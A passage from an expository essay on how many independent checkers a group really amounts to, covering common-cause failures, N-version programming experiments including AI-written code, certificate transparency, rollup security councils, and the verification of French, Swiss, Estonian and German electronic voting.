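| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the gap between 39% and 14% in the dust readings shows that some auditors still skewed their results. It also reduced the factories' pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

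In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than better auditors, caused the improvement, at least in this industry and over two years.

It's harder to say which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped by themselves, but they also argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat visits would leave auditors free to take money from the factory for a good report. Repeat visits would be a weak deterrent if factories could still reward lenient auditors with more work. Random assignment would be no use if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

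The new audits cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, not counting the repeat visits. The money came from a fund the researchers had raised for the experiment, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on all the factories, which none of them could withhold from a strict auditor. The colleges that made the repeat visits were also the authorised auditors for the state's most polluting factories, which were outside the experiment and still chose and paid their own auditors.

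## How many separate checkers a group amounts to

Suppose a factory under the old Gujarat rules had hired five auditors instead of one. All five would have depended on the factory for their next job and had the same reason to report clean smoke, so five good reports would have told the regulator little more than one. Checkers are independent if no common cause can make them miss the same fault together. Separate names and offices don't guarantee that, because checkers can still share any of these:

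- They may use the same software. If the programmer forgot one of the tests an election proof needs, everybody who runs that program will accept the same false proof.
- One funder may pay them all, as in Gujarat.
- They may take their data from one source. A server that hands out a doctored copy of the public record can fool everyone who downloads it.
- One gatekeeper may decide who can check, and leave out people who are likely to object.
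- They may have had the same training, and so overlook the same things.
- One court or government may have legal power over all of them and order them to keep quiet.

### Why adding checkers stops helping

A simple model shows how much a common cause matters. Let m be the chance that one checker misses a fault when no common cause is at work, and let β be the chance that a common cause blinds the whole group. The chance that all n checkers miss the fault is

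P(all miss) = β + (1 − β)m^n

The first term covers cases where the common cause occurs, and the second covers cases where it doesn't but every checker independently misses the fault.

Suppose five checkers each miss 30% of faults independently, and a common cause also makes all five miss together 5% of the time. Without the common cause, all five would miss a fault 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. With it, they all miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0024, or 5.2%, of the time, which is more than 20 times as often. The group is then about as good as 2.5 independent checkers with the same 30% miss rate, since 0.3^2.5 is about 5%.

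| Checkers in the group | All miss, no common cause | All miss, β = 5% | Independent checkers the group is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| 100 | practically zero | 5.0% | 2.5 |

The group always misses at least 5% of faults, however many checkers join, so three independent checkers are better than a hundred who share this weakness. Making each checker more careful hardly helps. If each of the five missed only 10% of faults instead of 30%, the group would still miss 5.0%. Halving β to 2.5%, with each checker still missing 30%, would cut the group's misses to 2.7%.

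Splitting the common cause helps much more. Suppose ten checkers all use one program, which cannot detect the fault 5% of the time. The chance that all ten miss it is 5.0%. If five of them switch to another program whose blind spots are independent of the first one's, that chance falls to 0.27%.

People can also disagree about β. An official may put it at 1%, while a citizen who distrusts the government may see a 50% chance that all the checkers would be under orders to hide a fraud. If she also thought before the vote that fraud was 50% likely, clean reports should lower that estimate only to about 33%, and a thousand reports would lower it no further than ten. To lower it further, she needs a checker whom the government can't give orders to.

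### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The gain from using two programs depends on whether people who write them separately make different mistakes. Engineers proposed N-version programming in the 1970s on the assumption that they do. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

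Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar echoes, apply 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew why independence mattered and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

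Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. They counted a failure on an input if any of its 241 results differed. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

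The students had not copied from one another. Each common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, which are on opposite sides of the country. One condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction, at an angle of zero, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

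The difficulty of a task can be a common cause of error among checkers. Two groups that have never met may each write a program to verify an election proof, and both may leave out the test that is easiest to forget. Difficulty is harder to remove than a shared funder, because it remains even when the checkers have no other link.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

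The critics said that their own study at UCLA had come out differently. Six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages, and of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this didn't test independence. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a test of independence has to count coinciding failures, which the UCLA team had not reported. The team had also given its programmers 64 pages of specification that fixed many of the algorithms, which in Knight and Leveson's view made the six designs practically the same.

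Critics also said that the students' methods had been too casual and that strict development rules would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average on only 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they admit that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities that used methods close to those the critics recommended. One of the critics had taken part in that study, which also found that failures were not independent.

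Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence. Their critics were right that one small program written by students can't show how large the problem is elsewhere, but Knight and Leveson had said so in the original paper, and they had not said that extra versions are useless. They report in their reply that a single program fails on about 700 inputs in a million and a majority vote of three fails on about 40. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that a vote of three would have failed on about one. The extra versions made the system about 17 times as reliable, while independent failures would have made it several hundred times as reliable.

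### The same task for AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI systems that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed all 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more of those 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

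Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that covers the points. Programs written in different languages and built with different companies' tools failed on exactly the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had ruled out ambiguity in the specification as a cause, but Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an unclear passage about angles.

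Ron and colleagues still consider majority voting useful because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures and the other 47 averaged about 173. In 68% of the groups of three, the majority never failed. Almost all the rest must have failed on about 419 inputs, the most for any group, or the average would have been lower. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made but not the mistake that many shared, as the model with β predicts.

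Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which kind of variety among programs helps most. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. Taking a majority vote among three or five programs gave about 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, but only about a quarter when one model wrote the whole group. Changing the language helped only a little, and changing the style of instruction hardly at all. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, which a cheat would often look for. Most of the models were small or already old, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. But the study suggests that if checkers all use the same AI model to write their verification programs,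 using different languages won't protect them much.

### Estimating β

An organiser who plants false results to test her checkers can also use those results to estimate how often the whole group misses one. If she plants 59 and each is caught by at least one of five checkers, she can be 95% confident that the group misses fewer than 5% of false results like these. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in a million, she would need to plant about three million. For this reason, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for it to be treated as an axiom.

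Planted errors are also limited to the kinds the organiser has thought of. If she trained with her checkers, she would probably overlook the same faults that they all do. Her estimate of β is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Three rules that fix a number

Most organisations that rely on several parties require a certain number of them and define what makes them separate, but don't estimate β.

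Web browsers count operators as well as logs when they check that a website certificate has been publicly logged. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate to be recorded in logs run by at least two different operators, and requires a third log if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* sets the same two-operator minimum by limiting how many logs from one operator count.

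Until 2022, Chrome required one of the logs to be Google's own. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the change and explained that two operators were still necessary because an incident might affect all of one operator's logs, or an operator might decide to stop running them. Requiring two operators is thus mainly a safeguard against one operator's logs failing or shutting down. It also means that an attacker who wants a log to hide a certificate has to win over two operators instead of one.

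Chrome counts two operators as different if they have separate entries in Google's list of logs, whatever they share. Google also decides which logs get onto the list, so every operator depends on its approval. Suvorov (2026), in *Static CT Logs*, noticed while testing his own monitoring program that most logs of a newer type run one of two pieces of software, so a flaw in either could affect several operators at once. The issuer of a certificate may also be one of the two operators. In the mailing-list discussion *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), Rob Stradling confirmed that the certification authority Sectigo sends its certificates to a fixed list of logs, which another participant had given as one run by Google and one run by Sectigo. If Sectigo issued a false certificate and wanted to hide it, Google's log would be the only outside obstacle.

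The website L2BEAT applies a different rule to rollups, the blockchain systems in which outsiders can challenge an operator's results. One basic requirement in its *The Stages Framework* is that at least five outside parties can submit a fraud proof. L2BEAT's reason is that such a system needs at least one honest party who verifies the results. That reason accounts for one challenger, and the other four are a safety margin. If each challenger were independently absent or careless 30% of the time, all five would fail together 0.24% of the time.

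But the requirement only covers who can challenge a result, and doesn't ensure that anyone will. In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, if the benefit of exposing a false result is ten times the cost of a check, there is a 5.6% chance that none of the five checks. The requirement also allows all five to use the same software, and every challenge passes through the rollup's own fraud-proof program. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes what happened when a bug was found in that program on one large rollup, OP Mainnet, in August 2024. The organisation behind the rollup can respond to such bugs by switching to a mode in which only it may post or challenge results, which leaves one challenger regardless of how many there were before.

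The challengers are backed by a security council, a group of named people who can overrule the software. To reach Stage 1, the middle grade on the scale, a rollup must ensure that, bugs aside, nobody can push through a false withdrawal without controlling at least 75% of its council. OP Mainnet's council has 13 members, so an attacker would need ten. If each member independently had a 10% chance of being bribed or hacked, the chance of losing ten would be less than one in 40 million. If there were also a 1% chance that a single court order, or a flaw in signing software they all used, could compromise ten of them at once, the risk would be about 1%. The 75% threshold therefore protects well against members being compromised separately, but the main risk comes from what they have in common.

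Under Switzerland's rules for electronic voting, the proofs need only one of the four control components to work properly. To help ensure that at least one does, the Federal Chancellery's ordinance requires the components to have diverse designs and to be operated and supervised independently. If each component had a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, all four would be compromised one time in 10,000.

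Swiss Post runs the whole system, so the four components share an owner. Its administrators connect to them through intermediary servers, and someone who controlled such a server might be able to reach several components at once. When Swiss Post introduced these servers, the Chancellery commissioned a separate review, *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*. Another inspection in autumn 2025 found high compliance overall, but also two breaches of the rules on physical access to the control components.

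The ordinance also makes the proof of the final count depend on the auditors' technical aids, so three audit teams that ran the same verification program would count as only one check if the program had a fault. The Chancellery commissions the independent bodies that examine the cryptography, the software and the data centres. This is reasonable, since somebody has to choose them, but a citizen who distrusts the Chancellery will have the same doubt about every examiner.

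### When everyone has to act

Under all these rules, a cheat has to defeat several parties, so adding another makes cheating harder. It can also make the system more fragile if every party has to act before there is a result.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members rarely checked their ballots in the study by Kiayias and colleagues, could not count the votes in its 2025 board election because one trustee lost his share of the private key. Voting ran on Helios from 13 October to 14 November for seven posts, including president and treasurer (IACR, 2025). The association had split the key among three trustees and required all three shares to decrypt the total, so that no two trustees could secretly learn the result or read individual votes. The ballots were intact and correctly encrypted, but they could not be decrypted without the missing share. The association's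 statement, reproduced in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*, called the loss an honest human mistake that could not be undone.

The association annulled the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) adds that the trustee resigned and that any two of the three key shares will be enough to decrypt the results in future.

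Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing his share and a 2% chance of being willing to collude, all independently.

| Shares needed to decrypt | Chance that nobody can count the votes | Chance that colluding trustees can read votes |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any one | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

With these numbers, requiring two shares instead of three makes a failed election about 50 times less likely and keeps the risk to secrecy small. The old three-share rule would also have let a dishonest trustee who expected his candidate to lose destroy his share and claim it was an accident. Requiring all three shares becomes more attractive if the trustees are more likely to collude than to be careless, or if a shared influence, such as an employer, could compromise several of them at once.

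One checker can normally raise an alarm without waiting for the others. But some officials may be tempted to announce a result only after every checker has approved it, which would let any one of them hold it up on purpose. Results could also get stuck by accident. If there are five checkers and each has a 2% chance of being ill, unreachable or bankrupt, this would happen almost 10% of the time.

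Letting anyone challenge a result also has a drawback. The rollup Kinto used to accept challenges only from the eight members of its security council, so a false result could stand only if all eight refused to act. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes open challenges as more robust, but notes that they would have exposed Kinto's proof system to severe delays from bad-faith challengers.

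Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by a week or two, which would give the others time to act. One honest member would then be enough to stop a theft temporarily, while a dishonest one could cause at most a short delay. A permanent decision would still need many members to agree.

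## Whether citizens accept checks made by others

Most citizens will never run a verification program, so a few checkers can secure public trust only if everyone else accepts their findings. France tried this arrangement when it appointed three researchers to check the online votes of its citizens abroad.

French citizens living abroad elect 11 members of the National Assembly. They could vote online in 2012 but not in 2017, after ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, advised against it. Online voting returned in 2022. According to RECEF's *La pratique du vote par internet en France* (2023), 250,566 people voted online in the first round and 273,927 in the second, about three quarters of the voters each time.

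In *Reversing, Breaking, and Fixing the French Legislative Election E-Voting Protocol*, Debant and Hirschi (2023) explain that French electoral law entitles each online voter to a digital receipt that lets her check that her vote was counted. The data-protection authority, CNIL, also recommends that voters be able to make this check with a body independent of the voting server. In *French 2022 legislatives elections*, Cortier, Gaudry and colleagues (2023) describe the 2022 vote as the first in which France introduced verifiability and a third party.

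### What the three researchers checked

The Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs ran the vote and commissioned Véronique Cortier, Pierrick Gaudry and Stéphane Glondu of Loria, a computer science laboratory in Lorraine. The French system was a variant of Belenios, an open-source system that the three had designed and that now handles a few thousand elections a year.

Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu (2022) describe in *Rapport de vérifiabilité* how they checked the encrypted ballots that the ministry sent them from each constituency after the polls closed. They verified that every ballot contained exactly one candidate or a blank vote, and recalculated each candidate's total from the cryptographic data. They also recalculated the reference code on every voter's receipt and published lists of the codes so that voters could look for their own. Each list came with its hash, so anyone could confirm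 that the recounted ballots were the ones voters were looking up.

The researchers wrote their own program for these checks and published its source code. They found no anomaly in the first round, and Cortier and colleagues reported none in the second.

Early in 2023 the Constitutional Council nevertheless annulled the results in three of the 11 constituencies. Cortier later told a parliamentary committee that in at least two of them, a large number of voters had never received the text messages with the codes they needed to vote. The annulments are consistent with the researchers' clean report. Someone who can't log in leaves no encrypted ballot, so the researchers' data could not have revealed the problem.

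The committee's record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête concernant l’organisation des élections en France* (2025), also shows that the three researchers had to assume each voter's computer was uncompromised and had encrypted the name she chose. France had no equivalent of the Swiss code sheets or the Estonian phone app for testing this. The researchers also had to work with the ballot box that the ministry gave them. Debant and Hirschi point out that one server held both of the secrets a voter needed to log in, so an attacker who controlled it could have cast ballots for people who never voted. Those ballots would have passed every test the researchers ran. Cortier told the committee that they had observed only a small part of the process.

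### Forty-five receipts

The three researchers could check the count themselves, but they needed voters' help to find out whether every ballot had reached the box. Each receipt carried a seal, the server's digital signature on the ballot's reference, and voters could submit the seal to the researchers' website. A valid seal for a missing ballot would have been evidence that others could check for themselves.

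In 2022, a voter who submitted her seal to the researchers during the voting period learned only that the signature was valid, and had to come back after the count to check that her ballot was there. The 2022 reports don't give the number of voters who came back. For the April 2023 by-elections in the three constituencies, the researchers followed a suggestion by Debant and Hirschi and kept every submitted seal, so that they could do the matching to ballots themselves and voters needed only one visit.

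Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu (2023, *Rapport de vérifiabilité individuelle*) report receiving 45 different seals over both rounds and finding a matching ballot for each. The table compares this number with the online votes that Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu (2023, *Rapport de vérifiabilité*) counted in the first round and Cortier and colleagues counted in the second. The last column shows what share of the ballots a cheat would have had to alter for these checks to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered ballot, if the checkers were a random sample.

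| Constituency and round | Online votes | Seals submitted | Share altered for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, first round | 6,303 | 2 | 78% |
| 2nd, second round | 7,163 | 4 | 53% |
| 8th, first round | 12,206 | 10 | 26% |
| 8th, second round | 12,652 | 13 | 21% |
| 9th, first round | 8,158 | 8 | 31% |
| 9th, second round | 8,759 | 8 | 31% |
| All | 55,241 | 45 | 6% |

About one online voter in 1,200 (0.08%) submitted a seal. Estonia's record rate is more than a hundred times as high. In the second round in the 8th constituency, the two candidates were 141 online votes apart, so switching 71 votes would have reversed their order online. The 13 seals gave a 7% chance of detecting such a switch. Paper votes also counted towards the seat, so the online order alone did not decide who won.

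The true rate was probably higher than 0.08%, because some voters may have checked elsewhere. Loria's *The security of electronic voting* (2023) explains that voters could also use the ministry's website in 2022, and that in both years they could search the published lists of references without submitting anything. But a check on the ministry's site does little for voters who suspect the ministry, and France appointed outside checkers for those voters.

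The researchers' own service also broke down. When they posted the first-round results on 3 April, the server's signing key was misconfigured, so the website treated it as invalid. Eighteen voters could not confirm that their ballots had counted. Nobody reported the problem to the researchers until 13 April, and they fixed it within the hour. They had planned to keep the service open for ten days after the count, so it was out of order for almost all of that period in the first round.

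Several people saw a check fail, but the three researchers heard nothing about it for ten days. This fault was harmless, but they would have had no earlier warning of a serious one, and the lack of reports would have been as misleading as it was in New South Wales.

### A flaw that the checks would have missed

While the researchers checked the ballots in 2022, Alexandre Debant and Lucca Hirschi studied the program that ran in voters' browsers. The vendor, Voxaly Docaposte, had published a specification, but it was too incomplete to describe the flaws they later found. Debant and Hirschi asked a few consenting voters to save everything their browsers received, and worked through more than 15,000 lines of deliberately scrambled code. A less scrambled version from a public trial in 2021 helped them reconstruct the rest.

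They found that the receipt a voter saw might not belong to the ballot her computer had sent. Someone who controlled the server, or only the connection to it, could have replaced her ballot and given her the receipt for another person's, much as in a clash attack. Her check would still have succeeded. So would the three researchers' checks, because the replacement was a valid ballot and the total was correct for the ballots in the box. A second weakness could have exposed how particular people had voted.

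Debant and Hirschi don't claim that anyone exploited the flaws, but they say an attack would have left no evidence. They reported the flaws to the ministry, ANSSI and the vendor, which all confirmed them. Belenios has neither flaw. Its French version had dropped voters' signatures on ballots to comply with a CNIL recommendation that ballots be anonymous, and the vendor had added a downloadable receipt without checking it properly.

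The ministry and the vendor had partly repaired the system by the time of the 2023 by-elections. The final page now showed a reference that the voter's own computer had calculated, and asked her to compare it with one sent by the server, which the program already did automatically. To catch the attack, she needed to compare the reference on the screen with the one on the downloaded receipt, but the instructions didn't mention this. A very careful voter could have done so, but there were probably few such voters, given 45 seals in 55,241 votes.

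The three checkers had done what the ministry asked, which did not include examining the voting program. Other auditors had examined the system, but the public could not see what their audits covered. A citizen who read "no anomaly detected" in 2022 could not easily have known that the phrase applied to the count and the list of references but not to the program both depended on.

Debant and Hirschi work at the same university as the three researchers who had just checked the election, which might raise doubts about their independence. They state that the three were under an embargo and could not discuss the subject with them. They also published their finding of a serious problem in that election, which supports their account. Still, the French public was reassured and then warned by the same laboratory.

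Cortier told the committee that the three no longer had any part in supervising the online vote in the 2024 legislative election. *Comment voter par internet* (2024), a guide to that election from the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, still told voters to download a receipt.

### Consulting an adviser

Cortier and Gaudry gave evidence on 6 February 2025 to a committee of inquiry into the organisation of French elections. Its rapporteur, Antoine Léaument, said that in a paper election the parties send people to watch the ballot box. He asked how they could do the same for an online vote, and whether every party would have to hire computer scientists.

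Gaudry replied that a system should not be kept secret just because few people are computer scientists, since citizens can delegate the verification to people of their choice. He compared this with legislation, which is hard to follow for someone who looks it up on the government's website. Because it is public, that person can ask an adviser of their choice to explain it. Cortier added that publishing a system's specification in effect delegates its examination to programmers and academics, as already happens with the protocol behind secure web pages. A party could write its own verification program, or run an existing one once enough people had confirmed that it was correct.

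The argument is a good one, but it depends on four conditions that legal advice usually meets:

- The rules are public.
- The citizen picks the adviser.
- The adviser can do the whole job.
- The citizen has some way of finding out that the advice was bad.

France's online vote did not fully meet the requirement that the rules be public, since Debant and Hirschi had to reconstruct most of them. This should improve. Clubic's *La CNIL se méfie toujours du vote électronique* (2026) reports that CNIL now recommends that vendors publish the voting protocol in advance for medium-risk elections. For the highest-risk elections, they should also publish the code that runs on the voter's device, where the flaw was. CNIL remains wary of online voting in political elections.

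The French practice differs most from Gaudry's analogy in who chooses the expert. The ministry that ran the vote chose the three researchers and sent them the encrypted ballots. A voter who preferred another expert could give him the source code of the verification program and the list of references, but he could not recount the votes without the ballots. Like a defendant whose lawyer is appointed by the prosecutor, the voter had no particular reason to believe that the ministry's experts were excellent, though they may have been.

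At the start of the hearing, Gaudry disclosed that several companies had paid for research contracts with the researchers' employer, the national research centre CNRS. These included Voxaly and Docaposte, the names under which the vendor of the 2022 system traded. There is no sign that this influenced the researchers' work, but a suspicious voter could reasonably count it against them, and she was not free to choose a checker without such ties.

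An adviser can't do the whole job either, because individual verification requires the voter's help. A lawyer also depends on his client's account of the facts, but clients normally take the trouble to give one. Here, the researchers had no seal to match for 55,196 of the 55,241 online ballots.

Bad legal advice often comes to light because the other side has a lawyer too, and a judge decides between them. A dispute over an election proof is in one respect easier to settle than a legal dispute, because correct programs always agree about a proof and a third person can rerun them. This works only if the data are public. When one appointed group holds the ballots, nobody outside it can check its work the way an opposing lawyer would.

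Delegation can therefore replace a citizen's own check of the count, provided that anyone can obtain the ballots and appoint a checker, but it can't replace the checks on her own ballot. Neither Cortier nor Gaudry claims that delegation makes online voting as good as paper. Cortier told Democracy Technologies that the best online systems are less secure than on-site paper voting as France organises it, and that online voting for citizens abroad is a compromise. At the hearing she accepted that online voting is suitable for them because it replaces postal voting, in which a voter can't be sure that her ballot arrives. Gaudry said that the small gains from online voting don't justify the risks for presidential, legislative and municipal elections within France.

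### The German ruling

The German Federal Constitutional Court took a stricter view in its judgment of 3 March 2009. About two million people in five states had voted in the 2005 federal election on Dutch-made Nedap machines, which recorded votes only electronically. Two voters objected that nobody could check the result. The court held that when a state uses electronic voting machines, citizens must be able to examine the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably and without special expertise. The machines failed this test, and so did the federal regulation that allowed them. The court let the election result stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated.

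The court started from the principle that all public authority comes from the people, who hand it over through elections. It reasoned that elections must therefore take place in public, and that people can have justified trust in the result only if they can see for themselves that the election was honest. The court considered software especially dangerous because a single error or manipulation can change many votes and is hard to notice, whereas fraud with paper ballots takes effort and risks discovery in each polling station. It concluded that official tests of sample machines and other security measures could not make up for citizens losing the ability to check.

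The claim about software is the easiest to defend, since a cheat who controls the voting program can alter any number of votes as easily as one. Cortier told the French committee that American researchers had installed the game Pac-Man on voting machines to show that the machines would run anything. She and Gaudry agree with the court about machines of this type. Pierre-Yves Cadalen, a member of parliament from Brest, raised the German decision and said that about a million French voters still used voting machines. Cortier replied that she didn't know why the machines were still in use, and Gaudry wanted the moratorium on new ones to become a ban.

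The claim that citizens must be able to see for themselves is harder to apply consistently. A German who watches the count in her own polling station sees a few hundred or a thousand votes counted and trusts others to count the rest. In 2021 nearly half of German voters voted by post, where nobody can watch them mark the ballot. The 2009 judgment accepted limits on public scrutiny of postal voting because voting by post helps more people to vote. Paper elections therefore also depend on delegation. Cortier said at the hearing that a voter can stay at the polling station all day or trust those who do.

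Anyone who can count can learn to watch a ballot box in a few minutes, so a citizen who distrusts the people in the room can replace them with her sister, her neighbour or a member of her own party. Perhaps a few thousand people in a large country can verify a cryptographic election proof, and she may know none of them. If she distrusts experts as a class, having more of them to choose from doesn't help her. This is the court's strongest argument against Gaudry, and he and Cortier partly concede it. Cortier named two advantages of French paper voting, its simplicity and the fact that voters can understand why it is secure.

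It is less clear whether expert checks are as inadequate as official tests. The Nedap machines left nothing that an outsider could examine afterwards, so the court was comparing what citizens could see for themselves with tests by the authorities. The court did not have to consider an election in which the encrypted ballots are public and any critic can recalculate the total. It did not rule out machines whose results citizens can check in another way, for instance against votes also recorded on paper.

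Read strictly, the requirement that voters be able to check without special expertise still rules out most cryptographic systems, because a voter who runs someone else's verification program and sees a green tick is relying on experts. Using paper ballots alongside the cryptography would satisfy both the court and Gaudry, but people voting from abroad by phone can't cast them.

The court's position seems right for national elections held within the country, where paper voting is available. Paper voting lets a citizen who trusts no expert check part of the election herself and replace any watcher she doubts. Gaudry's position is better for people who would otherwise vote by post, because they have already given up the chance to watch. The French system lacked some of what he asks for, but there was no technical obstacle to adding it.

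### Confidence in Estonia

Estonia has the longest record of how citizens respond to such a system. ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reviewed the country's rules in its *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025). It found that online voting had become the most widely used way to vote. ODIHR's earlier observers had reported generally high public trust, which they credited to the system's transparency, but the 2025 opinion added that political divisions persist.

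Transparency may have helped build trust, but the timing makes it hard to credit the phone check with much of it. About a quarter of Estonian voters voted online in the 2011 parliamentary election, two years before anyone could check a ballot. Even now, nine in ten online voters don't check. Most of the trust must therefore come from something other than voters' own successful checks, such as confidence in the electoral authorities, familiarity with the state's other digital services or the knowledge that other people can check.

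Comparing voters who check with voters who don't would not show whether checking creates confidence, because people who choose to check may have been unusually trusting or unusually suspicious to begin with. The same problem arises in comparing people who know a lot about the system with people who know little. Testing either effect would take an experiment in which researchers encouraged a random group of voters to check, or explained the system to them, and then compared their trust with that of the rest.

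In *Party Cues and Trust in Remote Internet Voting*, Piret Ehin and Mihkel Solvak (2021) used Estonian surveys from elections between 2005 and 2019 and found that trust in online voting differed with the party people supported. This is a correlation, so some voters may have picked a party because it shared their doubts. But party leaders reach far more people than verification does, and a voter who has never looked at the evidence can easily adopt their opinion.

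Arvo Aller, the parliament's second vice-president, requested ODIHR's review, asking whether it was "justified and safe" to go on using the system under current law. ODIHR declined to answer that directly, since the decision belongs to the state, and analysed the legal safeguards instead. Its advice closely matches the delegation argument. It recommends that independent bodies carry out the controls on the system, and that the law define which controls qualified citizen observers may carry out and who may run universal verification. It also suggests a right for observers to lodge complaints about online voting in the public interest, which would give a checker who finds a fault someone to report it to.

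ODIHR also warns against relying on experts alone. It wants any major change to the rules to have demonstrable support in parliament and among the public, and considers broad discussion essential for building trust. People who never agreed to a standard have little reason to be reassured when an outside body certifies that a system meets it.

### News of an audit

Experiments in the United States can separate cause from correlation better than the Estonian surveys, because researchers randomly assign what information each participant receives. The experiments mostly concern paper ballots, but they address whether people accept a check made by someone else.

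Jacob Jaffe, Joseph Loffredo and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in the Count*, surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Some of their experiments described a post-election audit and randomly varied its details, including who conducted it, how officials announced the results and how large a discrepancy it found. Who conducted the audit and how officials announced the results affected people's view of the election more than the size of the discrepancy did.

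Auditors care most about the discrepancy because it decides whether the announced winner really won. Most respondents saw it as a number without context and judged the audit by things they understood, which suggests that a mathematical guarantee may not persuade people by itself. They would probably judge a zero-knowledge proof the same way. Citizens who can't evaluate the proof can still form a view of the person who ran it, so the choice of checker matters more when the check is more technical.

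The result may not hold in real elections, because survey respondents have no stake in an imaginary audit. A voter whose candidate has just lost may respond very differently. Supporters of the losing side regularly have less confidence in the count than supporters of the winner, and the gap often reverses when the other party wins.

Reassurance from neutral sources seems least effective where it is most needed. In *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues tested the effects of such claims after the 2018 midterm elections. The claims reduced people's confidence, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Donald Trump, and corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore it.

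A later experiment was more encouraging. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of message in the United States and Brazil. One warned people of false claims in advance and gave them facts about the election. The other came from people who had no partisan reason to defend the result. Both raised confidence, mainly among those who had believed the most false claims. The experiment tested messages rather than audits, but it suggests that a clean check increases trust more if people hear beforehand how it will work and later hear the result from someone they would expect to be critical.

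### Checkers from the losing side

A critic's approval should persuade because a critic would probably report a real fraud. Suppose a doubter thinks it 50% likely that someone stole the election, while a supporter of the winner thinks it 1% likely. Both think that a checker appointed by the authorities would report fraud in 20% of stolen elections and 1% of honest ones, and that a checker chosen by the losing party would report it in 95% of stolen elections and 30% of honest ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each of them should assign to fraud after hearing a report.

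| Report | Doubter, who began at 50% | Winner's supporter, who began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities' checker finds no fraud | 45% | 0.8% |
| Losing party's checker finds no fraud | 7% | 0.1% |
| Authorities' checker finds fraud | 95% | 17% |
| Losing party's checker finds fraud | 76% | 3% |

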